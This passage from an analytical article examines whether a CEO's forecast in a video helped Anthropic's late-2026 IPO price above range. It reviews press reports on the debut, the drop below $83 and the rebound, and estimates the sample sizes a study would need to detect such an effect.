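The final price was 12% above the middle of the range. The higher price and the extra shares that Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* increased the sale by about a third, from $61 billion at the middle of the range to $81 billion. Dina (2026) noted in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* that the sale was bigger than that of the rocket company SpaceX.

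The forecast may have helped, but the timing is equally consistent with investors having liked something else in the 42-minute video, the prospectus or the meetings. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*, credited demand for the Claude models and Claude Code. The professional investors who told Krudy they had doubts also gave reasons unrelated to medicine. Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald called the valuation "too rich for our tastes", partly because of uncertainty about competition and the size of the market. The billionaire investor Ken Fisher thought better chances to buy a company's stock often come long after its IPO.

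A month before the video, one research firm valued Anthropic at $150 billion, while others expected the market to value it at up to $2 trillion, according to Slashdot's *Research Firm Calls Anthropic's Upcoming IPO 'Unprecedented Test of Investor Gullibity'* (2026). Because estimates differed by as much as thirteenfold, nobody could work out from the final price how much Amodei's one-sentence prediction had added.

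The 17% gain on the first day was close to the US average for IPOs since 1980, which is a little under 20% because underwriters usually set the price below what they expect the shares to trade at. Anthropic's shares rose even though US indexes hit seven-month lows that day, as Stan (2026) noted in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, but that could reflect enthusiasm for any part of the business.

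The later fall is no better evidence that investors had stopped believing Amodei. *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reported that the shares were below $83 before the market opened on 24 November, and *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) gave the day's closing price as $81.91. *Anthropic shares fall below $83 IPO price as AI stock selloff deepens* (Sunil, 2026) connected the fall to wider worries about AI companies' valuations and infrastructure spending. The analyst Dan Ives thought investors were moving into other stocks, though *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (Inquisitr, 2026) found no clear cause.

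By 3 December the shares had closed 64% above their low of eight days earlier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) linked the record high to news about encryption that can withstand quantum computers. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), a German market report, predicted that Anthropic's upcoming entry into the Nasdaq 100 would push the shares up further, presumably because funds that track the index would have to buy them.

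Investors could watch the same forecast throughout these weeks, so it is a poor explanation for the price falling and then rising, though it could still have raised the price slightly overall. 新浪科技 blamed part of the volatility on the small share of Anthropic's stock available to trade, which could also have given enthusiastic believers more influence than usual.

Even a careful study of share prices would probably fail to detect the forecast's effect. Suppose the forecast added half a percent to the price and the shares normally move by 5% a day for other reasons. A researcher would need roughly 400 days on which investors first heard the forecast to distinguish its effect from chance. There was only one such day, and Anthropic also announced its price range that day.

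The underwriters have better evidence in their order book, which records how many shares each investor requested and at what price. If small investors' orders jumped soon after the clip spread on X, while large funds' orders did not, that would suggest the clip had an effect, though it would not rule out other causes. Internal emails might also show why Anthropic kept the sentence in the video and whether it tested the video on investors first.

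Researchers could test whether the disease sentence could sell shares by showing the video to people who had not heard about the controversy, cutting the sentence for a random half of them, and asking everyone how much they would invest. To have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as a tenth of the standard deviation in their answers, the researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group. Participants would be investing imaginary money, and small investors may react differently from the managers of large funds. But a clear difference between the groups would be much stronger evidence than anything in Anthropic's share price.
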